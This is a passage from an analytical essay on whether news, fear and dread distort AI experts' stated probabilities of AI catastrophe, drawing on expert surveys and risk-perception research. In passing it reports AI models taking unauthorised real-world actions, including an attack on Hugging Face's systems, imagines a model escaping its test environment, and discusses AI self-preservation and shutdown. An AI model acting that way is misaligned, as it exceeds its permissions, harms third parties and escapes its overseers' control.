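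People may base a judgment on how easily examples come to mind or on how many they can recall. In a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people who had to list twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to list six, apparently because twelve were hard to find. Later work by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found more support for the simpler idea that people go by the number of cases they can recall. If Schwarz was right, asking experts to list ten ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe might lower their estimates of that risk.

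Vivid examples are usually upsetting, so availability and affect are hard to tell apart. Efendić tried to separate them in an experiment. Before each estimate, participants had to list either two or eight people from their own circle who had died of that cause. They also saw either an upsetting photograph, such as a car crash, or no photograph. Asking for eight people instead of two raised the median estimate from 25,000 deaths to 30,000, while the photographs made no significant difference. If a survey question raised an AI expert's odds by the same proportion, a probability of 2% would become about 2.4%.

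This is weaker evidence against affect than it looks. The photographs lowered participants' ratings of how they felt only from 18.5 to 17.4 on a 100-point scale, presumably because they already felt bad about stomach cancer. Since the experiment hardly changed feelings, it can't show that feelings don't matter. In the recall task, participants couldn't name anyone in 63% of cases, so being asked for eight may have worked partly as a hint that such deaths are common, although Efendić found no significant effect in the cases where participants named nobody. A further analysis suggested that recalling more deaths made people feel worse, which raised their estimates, but this result only just reached statistical significance. If it holds up, availability and affect are stages of a single process, and frightening news would act through both.

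### Perceived nuclear risk and the news

No AI expert can recall an AI catastrophe, so they must draw on scenarios, films, near misses and news when they imagine one. Nuclear war is similar, since hardly anyone alive remembers a nuclear attack. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made nuclear war front-page news, and three days later Russia put its nuclear forces on high alert.

In *Apocalypse now or later?*, Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024) surveyed 397 Italians, with an average age of 28, three times between March and July 2022. Participants rated on seven-point scales how worried they were about a nuclear world war and how probable they thought it was. For one probability item, they were asked to analyse the facts "coldly", as if they were military analysts. The researchers also counted war-related headlines in Italian online newspapers over the same months and measured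 their emotional language.

Perceived probability fell steadily, following the volume of war news. Worry fell steeply at first and then more slowly, following the tone of the headlines, which became markedly less fearful between March and May. Of the 397 participants, 383 answered through the third wave, so dropout can't explain the declines.

However, the actual danger may have declined too. Official nuclear threats became rarer and milder over the same months, and a well-informed analyst might also have lowered her estimate. The resemblance between the curves rests on only three points in time, and many other things changed over that period. The participants were members of the public who chose points on a scale, so we can't tell how many percentage points their beliefs moved. Survey wave, sex, age and education together explained only 6% of the variation in perceived probability, while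 stable differences between participants explained about half.

### How AI experts' answers have changed

In 2022, ESPAI respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In 2023, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so respondents had seen both substantial new evidence and a lot of excited news coverage.

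The median date moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but dates exaggerate changes of opinion when the probability rises slowly from year to year. Suppose the 2022 respondents' combined probability rose by one percentage point a year in the years before 2060. They would then have given about 37% for 2047, compared with 50% from the 2023 respondents. The difference is about 0.5 in log-odds, which seems a reasonable response to an unusually eventful year for the field. Some of the shift may also reflect who answered, because the 2022 survey covered authors at two conferences and the 2023 survey covered six venues.

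The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at about 5%. This is some evidence against the idea that news coverage drives the answers, since in 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the median can miss small changes when many respondents choose round numbers. An expert whose estimate rises from 4% to 6% may well answer 5% both times.

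LEAP provides better evidence because it can ask the same people the same question more than once. Its first repeated question used the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7, electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels that AI might reach by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

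These are small changes for nine months in which AI advanced quickly. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. If striking AI news had pushed the whole panel upward, very few participants should have moved down that far. The pattern looks more like a modest shared shift combined with considerable individual movement in both directions, some of it due to new reasoning and some probably due to occasion noise. However, the scale measures how important AI will be, so a panellist could become much more afraid without changing their answer.

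Experts cite recent events when they explain their forecasts. In LEAP's wave of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI already had dangerous abilities. Others argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The same recent event can therefore push forecasts in opposite directions, depending on how experts interpret it.

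### A test for excess movement

It is hard to tell whether a particular change in a forecast was too large, because that depends on how strong the evidence was. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin avoid this problem in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) with a test that uses only the sequence of probabilities a forecaster gives. Nobody has to judge the evidence or know the outcome, which makes the test unusually suitable for questions about AI in 2050 or 2100.

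The test starts from the fact that a rational forecaster can't expect her probability to change in a particular direction. If she gave 10% today and expected to give 15% next month, she should already have moved. Let p be her probability now and p′ her probability after the next piece of news, so that the average of p′ over everything she might learn equals p. Augenblick and Rabin measure her uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Writing E for the average, her uncertainty after the news will on average be

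E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − E[p′²] = p(1 − p) − E[(p′ − p)²].

The last term is the average squared change in her probability, so her uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls by that amount on average. The same is true of every later piece of news, so over any period the sum of her squared changes should on average equal the fall in p(1 − p).

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and then learns the answer all at once. One time in ten, her forecast rises to 100%, a squared change of 0.81. The other nine times, it falls to 0%, a squared change of 0.01. The average squared change is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which equals her initial uncertainty, 0.1 × 0.9, although neither individual squared change does.

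Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, raises it to 30% after an alarming incident, returns to 10% when the news dies down, and then repeats the cycle. Each of the four changes is 0.2, so her total movement is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16. Her uncertainty, p(1 − p), shows no net fall because she ends where she began. This much movement with no net reduction in uncertainty is what one would expect from someone who overreacts to each event and then calms down.

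Even so, she may be rational. Perhaps both incidents were alarming until investigations found harmless explanations. A rational forecaster at 10% can reach 30% in at most one case out of three, because otherwise her average forecast would exceed 10%. For a similar reason, she can return from 30% to 10% in at most seven cases out of nine. The probability that she completes both round trips is therefore at most (1/3 × 7/9)², or about 7%. Someone who searched a hundred rational forecasters' records could find several such paths and mistake them for panic.

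An analyst can learn more from many forecasts, but only if they concern different questions. Suppose that between two surveys a rational forecaster at 10% has one chance in four of rising to 30% and otherwise falls to about 3.3%. Her movement, meaning the squared change in her forecast, exceeds the fall in her uncertainty by 0.16 if she rises and falls short of it by 0.053 if she doesn't. These differences average zero and have a standard deviation of about 0.09. To have an 80% chance of detecting forecasters whose movement is on average twice as large as it should be, an analyst would need roughly 380 unrelated questions. Asking 380 experts about the same catastrophe would be a poor substitute, because their forecasts rise and fall together in response to the same incidents.

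Occasion noise also inflates measured movement. If an expert's real opinion stays at 10% but her answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, as in the earlier illustrations, they vary by about 4.5 percentage points. Each change between answers then adds about 2 × 0.045², or 0.004, to her movement, so the eleven changes across twelve monthly answers add about 0.045. That is half the total movement a forecaster at 10% should expect before the question is resolved, and none of it is a response to events. An analyst can remove most of this noise by applying the test to the panel's average. But the average can respond slowly to news even when every panellist is rational, because some experts may learn of it a month after others.

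The test also can't detect a distortion that never changes. If constant dread keeps an expert's forecast at 5.3% when the evidence supports 2%, her forecast doesn't move and her uncertainty doesn't fall, so she passes.

The published AI surveys don't yet contain enough repeated answers for a proper test. ESPAI mostly reaches new people in each wave, and LEAP first repeated a question in spring 2026, which gives one change per person. Metaculus, a website where users can revise their forecasts at any time, is more promising because it keeps dated forecast histories for many AI questions. But its users are a mixed group, and some leave old forecasts unchanged for months, which makes the site's average react slowly to news.

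### Comparing answers just before and just after an event

If something unexpected happens while a survey is open, the organiser can also estimate its effect by comparing people who answered shortly before it with people who answered shortly after. Who falls in which group is largely due to chance, much as in a randomised experiment. Political scientists often use this design to study how attacks and scandals change public opinion.

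LEAP's spring wave asked experts when AGI would arrive. On 8 May 2026, three days before the three-week survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had doubled the length of the software tasks that AI could complete, from 1.5 hours to 3.1. Comparing the AGI forecasts of experts who answered in April with those of experts who answered on 9 May or later, and so could have known this, could show how far one impressive result moves long-range forecasts.

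The comparison would be rough. If the panel's 339 experts had answered at an even rate, only about 46 would have answered in the last three days. With the standard deviation of 1.1 in log-odds assumed earlier, the organisers could reliably detect only a shift at least as large as one from 2% to 3.2%. People who answer at the last minute may also be busier or less interested than the others, so the groups could have differed all along. If everyone had answered the same question in an earlier wave, the organisers could compare how much each person changed. This would cancel out personal bias and let them detect a shift from 2% to about 2.7%.

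A large one-off survey makes a sudden shift easier to detect because it has more respondents. If an event had occurred halfway through ESPAI's 2023 wave, and all 2,778 respondents had received the question, the organisers could have detected a shift from 2% to about 2.2%.

A difference between forecasts made before and after an event can still reflect both what experts learned and how the event made them feel. One way to separate the two is to also ask about risks unrelated to the event. For example, an AI model's escape from its test environment provides no evidence about asteroids or volcanoes. If experts who answered after the escape also give higher probabilities for those hazards, the feeling it caused has probably raised their estimates, as happened with the volunteers who read Johnson and Tversky's newspaper stories. If only the AI estimates rise, the cause could be either the evidence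 or a fear of AI in particular.

Surveying the same experts again later helps separate overreaction from a reasonable update. Suppose their median is 5% just before an incident, 8% just after it and 6% a month later. In log-odds, the median rose by 0.50 and then lost about three-fifths of that rise. Because fear tends to fade while evidence keeps its value, the part that disappeared is a plausible estimate of the overreaction, provided that nothing in the meantime made the incident look less serious. Organisers could also ask experts in advance how they would respond to a particular event. If an expert said in April that a three-hour result would bring her AGI date forward by a year, but she brings it forward by six years when this happens in May, she has reacted more strongly than she had thought reasonable.

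The choice of event matters too. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. LEAP's wave on major risks had closed two days earlier, and the next one opened on 16 June. If both waves had included the same questions, they would have given an almost perfect comparison of forecasts before and after the suspension. But the later wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about the benefits of AI, such as longer lives and faster economic growth. Even with matching questions, the suspension would have been relevant evidence for some of them. A government that has just restricted access to two models is more likely to restrict another release, so an expert would have been right to raise that forecast. The suspension's implications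 for the risk of a catastrophe are much less clear.

### The September 2026 warnings

The warnings of September 2026 show how hard it is to isolate an event. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on 7 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high".

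Suppose an outside expert puts the risk at 5%, and Hubinger's 10% answers the same question. If she gives his opinion a fifth of the weight in log-odds, because he knows unreleased systems that she can't examine, she should move to about 5.8%. If she instead goes to 10% in September and is back at 5% by November, her September answer probably reflected fear caused by the warnings more than the information in them.

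She should also allow for how she came to hear these opinions. Researchers who think the risk is small seldom resign in public, and they would get little coverage if they did. The alarming examples she remembers are therefore a skewed sample of what laboratory staff believe. The numbers weren't entirely new either. Nolan points out that the median answer in the 2022 ESPAI was already 10% when the question specifically mentioned losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure is considerably more pessimistic, however, because it covers only the next ten years, while ESPAI's question had no time limit.

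In the same week as the resignation, on 8 September, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and said that it had begun to train a much more powerful one. Before that, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including an attack on the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. By 23 September, according to the Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), several executives had endorsed slowing the technology down. A survey that compared August with October would measure the combined effect of all these events. The day of the resignation is also slightly uncertain, since TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) seems to place it on the Tuesday. An analyst would have to leave out answers from both possible days.

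No published panel appears to have asked experts the same risk question shortly before and after the warnings. The latest LEAP wave with public results closed on 7 July. The November survey result that Sandle reported concerns policy preferences rather than risk estimates.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed national security leaders before the summer's incidents. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says she is "sure they would have influenced the results". She may well be right, but the incidents could have made the answers either better or worse.

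### Have experts updated too little?

The AI record so far contains more signs of underreaction to news than of overreaction. A forecaster who overreacts later has to move back, while one who underreacts has to keep moving in the same direction. ESPAI's date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved earlier between 2016 and 2022 and again in 2023, and LEAP's panel raised its estimate of AI's importance between 2025 and 2026. None of these changes reversed the one before.

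In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, Stephanie Chan writes that she has been surprised every few months by how fast AI advances, "no matter how often I update my predictions". A rational forecaster should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress. One who is surprised only by fast progress should predict faster progress next time. Chan had reason to stress the speed of progress in a statement calling for tools to slow it, but her account fits the forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the tournament's experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

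Augenblick and Rabin's test can also identify underreaction. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and rises to 100% in steps of five percentage points as an event becomes certain. Her movement, the sum of her 18 squared changes, is 18 × 0.0025 = 0.045, but her uncertainty falls by 0.09. If her forecasts usually move like this, she is responding too weakly to each piece of evidence.

In 2025, Murphy and colleagues report, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. The 60% forecast wasn't a bad one, since it rated the event likelier than not, but the proof came much earlier than the forecast suggested. If the yearly chance had been constant, 60% by 2040 would imply only about 8% by November 2026. Most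 experts presumably expected the yearly chance to grow over time, which would make the early figure even smaller.

LEAP's spring forecasts for software tasks may prove too cautious in the same way. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute gives 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. But Mythos alone had just doubled the measured task length, and reaching eight hours would take less than one and a half more doublings.

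These examples all come from the same few years of unexpectedly fast progress, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to many independent ones. A forecaster who had been too cautious about this one technology would produce all of them. Still, they give survey organisers reason not to assume that a sudden change in experts' timelines must be an overreaction.

They provide much less evidence about forecasts of catastrophe. An expert can react too weakly to a benchmark result and too strongly to a colleague's resignation. ESPAI's respondents may even have changed their risk estimates too little in 2023. LEAP's experts associate faster progress with a much higher risk, so one might have expected a 13-year change in timelines to raise the median risk estimate above 5%. But respondents had also spent a year with chatbots that were mostly polite and helpful, which may have reassured them.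 The published medians can't show whether these considerations balanced each other or respondents simply repeated a familiar number.

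## Does dread raise stated probabilities of catastrophe?

The effect of alarming news fades, but an expert may dread an AI catastrophe for years. If her dread is constant, changes in her forecasts won't reveal its effect. She also can't discount it the way people discounted their gloom on rainy days once an interviewer mentioned the weather, because her dread comes from the thing she is judging. The belief that dread raises probability estimates comes mainly from research on how the public sees dangerous technologies, and most of those studies didn't ask for probabilities.

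### How psychologists measured dread

Car crashes kill far more people than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. To explain such differences, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues (*How safe is safe enough?*, 1978) asked members of a civic organisation in Oregon and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies for risk, benefit and nine other characteristics. These included whether people accept the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how well scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Another was whether people can think about the risk calmly or dread it at a gut level.

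Many of these ratings are correlated. Paul Slovic's 1987 review, *Perception of Risk*, described how factor analysis, which condenses correlated ratings into a few dimensions, reduced them to two main ones. A hazard scores high on the first, "dread risk", if people see it as uncontrollable, dreaded, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in how its risks and benefits are distributed. The second, "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to do harm. Among the public, a hazard's dread score was the best predictor of its perceived risk, and people wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded most.

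Only one component of dread risk is an emotion. The others describe the hazard, so a calm person could agree that an asteroid strike would be uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Psychologists still disagree about whether dread risk measures fear or just the severity of the consequences.

Ratings of perceived risk, like ESPAI's ratings of concern, aren't probabilities, because they can reflect severity as well as likelihood. When Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked similar groups how many people each of the 30 hazards kills in a typical year, nuclear power received the lowest estimate. The same people rated its risk highest, apparently because they had a rare disaster in mind. A small group of professional risk assessors ranked its risk twentieth, and their ratings followed the number of deaths much more closely.

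ESPAI and LEAP specify the catastrophe and ask only for its probability, so its severity shouldn't affect the answers. The dread ratings are a reason to suspect that it does, but they can't show this.

### Judging by feeling

The affect heuristic is a more specific theory of how fear could enter an estimate. According to this theory, people judge a hazard by consulting their overall feeling about it, because this mental shortcut (or heuristic) is quicker than listing the arguments. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the speed of such feelings with the word "treasure", which evokes a pleasant reaction before the reader has thought about it.

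In the real world, risk and benefit tend to go together, since society seldom tolerates something both dangerous and useless. But if the theory is right and people judge both from one feeling, they should see the technologies they like as safe and useful, and those they dislike as dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this in two experiments with students, in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*.

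In the first, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and surfing. Half of them had about five seconds per rating, with an on-screen countdown, which left little time for analysis. For each item, Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. It averaged −0.12 among the unhurried students and −0.37 among the hurried ones. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.71. The difference was smaller when they calculated a correlation for each student across the items (−0.33 against −0.45), and it was only borderline statistically significant.

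In the second experiment, Finucane and colleagues changed what people knew about a technology by giving 213 students in Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. After students read about the good safety record of nuclear power, their average risk rating fell from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. Their average benefit rating rose from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text hadn't mentioned benefits.

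The individual answers were less consistent. The texts changed the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and did not change in 31%. Some students may also have reached the new rating by reasoning, for example, that if nuclear power is safe, a country can build more of it and benefit more. Finucane and colleagues accept that their experiments don't rule this out.

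The inverse relation between risk and benefit ratings holds even when different people give each rating, so a wish to give consistent answers can't fully explain it. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) had separate groups of young Swedish adults rate the risks and the benefits of 64 activities. The correlation between the average ratings was −0.86, almost identical to the −0.85 in a group that rated both.

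### Are experts immune?

Expertise helps in some ways. In the 1990s, Slovic and other researchers surveyed toxicologists and the public. The toxicologists paid close attention to dose, while many members of the public thought that even a tiny exposure to a cancer-causing chemical was dangerous. But toxicologists, like the public, saw risk and benefit as inversely related. They rated chemicals as good or bad, then judged the risk of an exposure far below the level that would worry a regulator. Nearly all of them gave higher risks to the chemicals they disliked, although the risks at that dose should have been uniformly small.

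Evidence from other fields is mixed. In *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021) say research is inconclusive on whether expertise weakens the affect heuristic. They expected people who enjoy hard thinking to be less prone to it, but their survey of 3,228 Swedes found the reverse. For genetically engineered crops, the correlation between rated harm and benefit to humans was −0.51 among those who most enjoyed hard thinking and +0.36 among those who least enjoyed it. The positive figure may partly reflect careless answers, because people who tick similar numbers all the way down a page produce a positive correlation. Still, the result gives no reason to expect AI researchers, who presumably like thinking, to be immune.

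All of these studies used ratings of risk or harm. They show that feelings affect how dangerous something seems to students, the public and at least one group of professionals, but not how much feelings would change a probability estimate.

### Do worse outcomes seem more likely?

In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed volunteers recruited online a picture of an orchard with more than 2,000 coloured cells, one for each tree. The volunteers estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random, and they could see the correct answer in the proportion of bad trees. Some read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and others that they merely tasted sour. Both groups saw the same pictures, in which the bad trees were rare, about half of the total or very common.

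Harris and colleagues found in all three experiments of this kind that volunteers gave higher probabilities when the apples were poisonous. Their test statistics imply average differences of about 5, 3 and 3 percentage points, which did not vary significantly with how common the bad trees were. An increase of three points hardly matters at 50%, but it would turn a 2% risk of extinction into 5%. However, volunteers answered in steps of five points, which is too coarse to show what happens to probabilities as small as 2%.

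Harris and colleagues favour caution over dread as the explanation. Underestimating the chance of a poisoned apple could lead to the girl's death, while overestimating it would cause her father some unnecessary worry. People may therefore raise their estimates to be on the safe side when somebody might act on them. In a further experiment, all the bad apples were poisonous. Some volunteers read that the farmer wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, and others read that he could do nothing more to protect his daughter. Estimates were about 3 points higher when the farmer still had a decision to make. Fear alone would probably have the opposite effect, since a danger is usually more frightening when nobody can control it.

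The last experiment, about aircraft debris that might fall on a town or on wasteland, gave weaker support. Severity raised estimates when the air force wanted to use the estimates, but not when it had no alternative site. However, the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

A short calculation shows how large such caution could be. Suppose an expert isn't sure what probability the evidence supports, and that each point of underestimation costs k times as much as a point of overestimation. If she raises her answer slightly, she gains k units whenever the right figure lies above it and loses one unit whenever it lies below. Let F be the chance that the right figure lies below her answer. She should stop raising it when the two balance:

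k(1 − F) = F, or F = k/(k + 1).

With k = 1, she gives the middle of her range. With k = 3, she gives a figure that she thinks has a 75% chance of being too high. If the middle of her range is 2% and her uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, raising k from 1 to 3 raises her answer from 2% to about 3.9%. This can happen even if she feels no fear and her private opinion is sound.

AI experts are in much the same position as the volunteers who advised the farmer, because they know that policymakers read the surveys. A researcher who believes the probability is 3% might report 5% if they think complacency is the greater danger, or 1% if they think overregulation is.

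### Ignoring probabilities when choosing

People often confuse these effects with probability neglect, which concerns what people do about a risk. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue that people overcome by strong emotions ignore probability and exaggerate the benefits of precautions. A frightened person might pay as much to remove a 1% risk as a 10% risk, and still state both probabilities correctly.

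For *Too Worried to Judge*, Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018) had 143 psychology students in Barcelona read that 4 in 100 women over 50 have breast cancer and that 20 in 100 women over 40 have high blood pressure. The students rated cancer as more severe and more worrying but less probable, as the figures implied. Yet they recommended a mammogram much more strongly than a low-salt diet (7.3 against 5.6 on an eight-point scale). Their ratings of severity and worry best explained how strongly they recommended the mammogram, while their estimates of probability helped to explain their advice about the diet.

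An AI expert could estimate the probability of catastrophe soberly and still support a halt to development because the outcome horrifies her. Her support might be reasonable, since severity should count in a decision. Her strong policy views are therefore not evidence that she inflated her estimate.

### What messages about AI risk do to people

Several researchers have shown people frightening material about AI and measured their opinions afterwards. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, one of them randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read a frightening, hopeful or mixed article about AI catastrophe. The frightening article raised perceived risk most and the hopeful one least. On a seven-point scale for the risk of extinction from AI, 9% of the frightening article's readers chose the highest point, compared with 2% of the control group. Estimates of how likely such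 a catastrophe was within five or ten years showed the same pattern.

Readers' self-reported fear statistically explained much of the increase. But only the hopeful article described promising efforts to reduce the risk, and knowing about those efforts is a good reason to give a lower probability, regardless of how one feels. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset its effect.

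For the largest experiments, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) at the University of Zurich recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online studies in which participants saw five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, present harms such as bias, or benefits of AI. A control group saw none. They mainly tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, and found no consistent sign that it does.

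Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. These increases were modest, at 6% or 7% of the distance between the ends of the scale. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The question asked how likely AI was to cause or "be capable of causing" the harm, and people can easily become more convinced that AI could do something without thinking it much more likely that it will.

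*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) asked attendees directly for a probability. At the event, held at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation with him, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

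Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This makes the change look larger than it was, because a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by a whole range. With each answer set to the middle of its range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer, six gave a lower one and 54 didn't change theirs. In log-odds, the mean rose by about 0.26, and a shift of that size would turn 2% into 2.6%.

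Self-selection largely explains why the audience's initial estimates were so high. When ESPAI put a nearly identical question to AI researchers in 2023, without the assumption of unimpeded development, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. People who attend an evening talk with such an alarming title are likely to be worried already. Self-selection can't by itself explain why their answers changed during the event, but it does limit what the change implies for other people. Those who already take an argument seriously may be easier to persuade, and those who were unimpressed may have left without filling in the second survey. There was also no control group, and some attendees may have felt they were expected to give a higher number, although the survey was anonymous.

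The change varied with what people already knew. Among the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the topic, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, eight didn't change their answer and two lowered it. Ten people are far too few to show that experts resist such messages, and self-description is weak evidence of expertise. But the results suggest that researchers can't assume a change in the public would also occur among specialists, who have usually heard the arguments before.

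Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Kestin and Soares isolated the effect of dread, because headlines and talks give people information as well as any fear they cause. The same is true of the warnings of September 2026.

### Does dread inflate AI experts' estimates?

The most relevant evidence on experts comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. He asked how familiar they were with several ideas from AI safety research and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One idea was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

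Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. This is possible, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in agreement. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who knew these ideas much better than the others did. Their average agreement with the statement was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics. This group alone could have produced most of the correlation. Familiarity was also almost unrelated to whether respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, as 77% did.

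Even a strong correlation would not show what caused it. Studying the arguments might make people worried, or worried people might seek out the arguments. A further complication is that familiarity was unrelated to the Harvard audience's estimates before the event.

Field also ran an experiment in which respondents read one of four texts, including a vivid and emotional scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a sober argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. None of the texts changed their opinions significantly, and the emotional scenario had no more effect than the others. This seems to be only weak evidence against an effect of dread, because just 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text. A comparison of two groups of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale, roughly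 four times the effect that Hoes and Gilardi found in the public. Field also had earlier ratings from the same people, which makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but it could still have missed a moderate effect. He measured agreement with statements, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown how much the texts changed stated probabilities.

No published study appears to have made AI experts more afraid while keeping the evidence constant and then recorded their probabilities of catastrophe. Critics sometimes point out that the experts with the highest estimates are also the most frightened, which would be true even if fear had no influence on the estimates. An expert who puts the risk of extinction at 20% after careful thought has much more to be afraid of than one who, equally carefully, puts it at 1%. Laboratory research has found that fear from an unrelated cause makes people more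 pessimistic, so fear could also raise experts' estimates, but this finding doesn't show how much of any expert's estimate comes from fear.

Other pressures could push answers down. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called existential risk narratives "fearmongering", and a *Washington Post* article quoting critics who compared such claims to religion. A researcher who expects that reaction from colleagues may play down her estimate or avoid thinking about the subject. In an AI safety organisation, researchers may instead be embarrassed to give a low estimate. Anonymous surveys should reduce both pressures, but they can't undo the effect of years spent among people who share one view.

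Career choice adds another distortion, because people who choose to work in AI may be inclined to think its dangers manageable, as Kestin and Soares note. Someone who considers the technology a menace is less likely to spend ten years building it, unless she joins the minority who work on safety. Similarly, Slovic and his colleagues found that toxicologists employed by industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than those at universities did. People with different beliefs may choose different employers, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that either group was more emotional.

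If people judge risks by how they feel, enthusiasm for AI should lower researchers' estimates of its dangers, just as dread raises them. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible. Those who wanted it soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (3.4 on the five-point scale), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8). The affect heuristic predicts this pattern, but people who believe that AI can always be turned off also have a good reason to want AGI sooner.

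Direct evidence that people raise their probabilities for outcomes they want is weak. The psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu found that volunteers rated good outcomes as more likely than neutral ones in only about 30% of some 1,300 judgments. LEAP's experts associate rapid progress with better health and more wealth but also with a higher risk of catastrophe, which suggests they don't derive every answer from one overall feeling.

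If dread raises estimates of catastrophe and enthusiasm lowers them, the combined effect depends on who answers the survey. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 2%, dread adds 1 to a respondent's log-odds and enthusiasm subtracts 1. Frightened respondents will say 5.3% and enthusiasts 0.7%. With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel in the average log-odds. With seven enthusiasts for every three frightened respondents, the average corresponds to about 1.4%, which is too low. Most of LEAP's experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States, so if feelings distort the panel's estimates of catastrophe, those estimates may well be too low.

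## How much do wording and answer format change the number?

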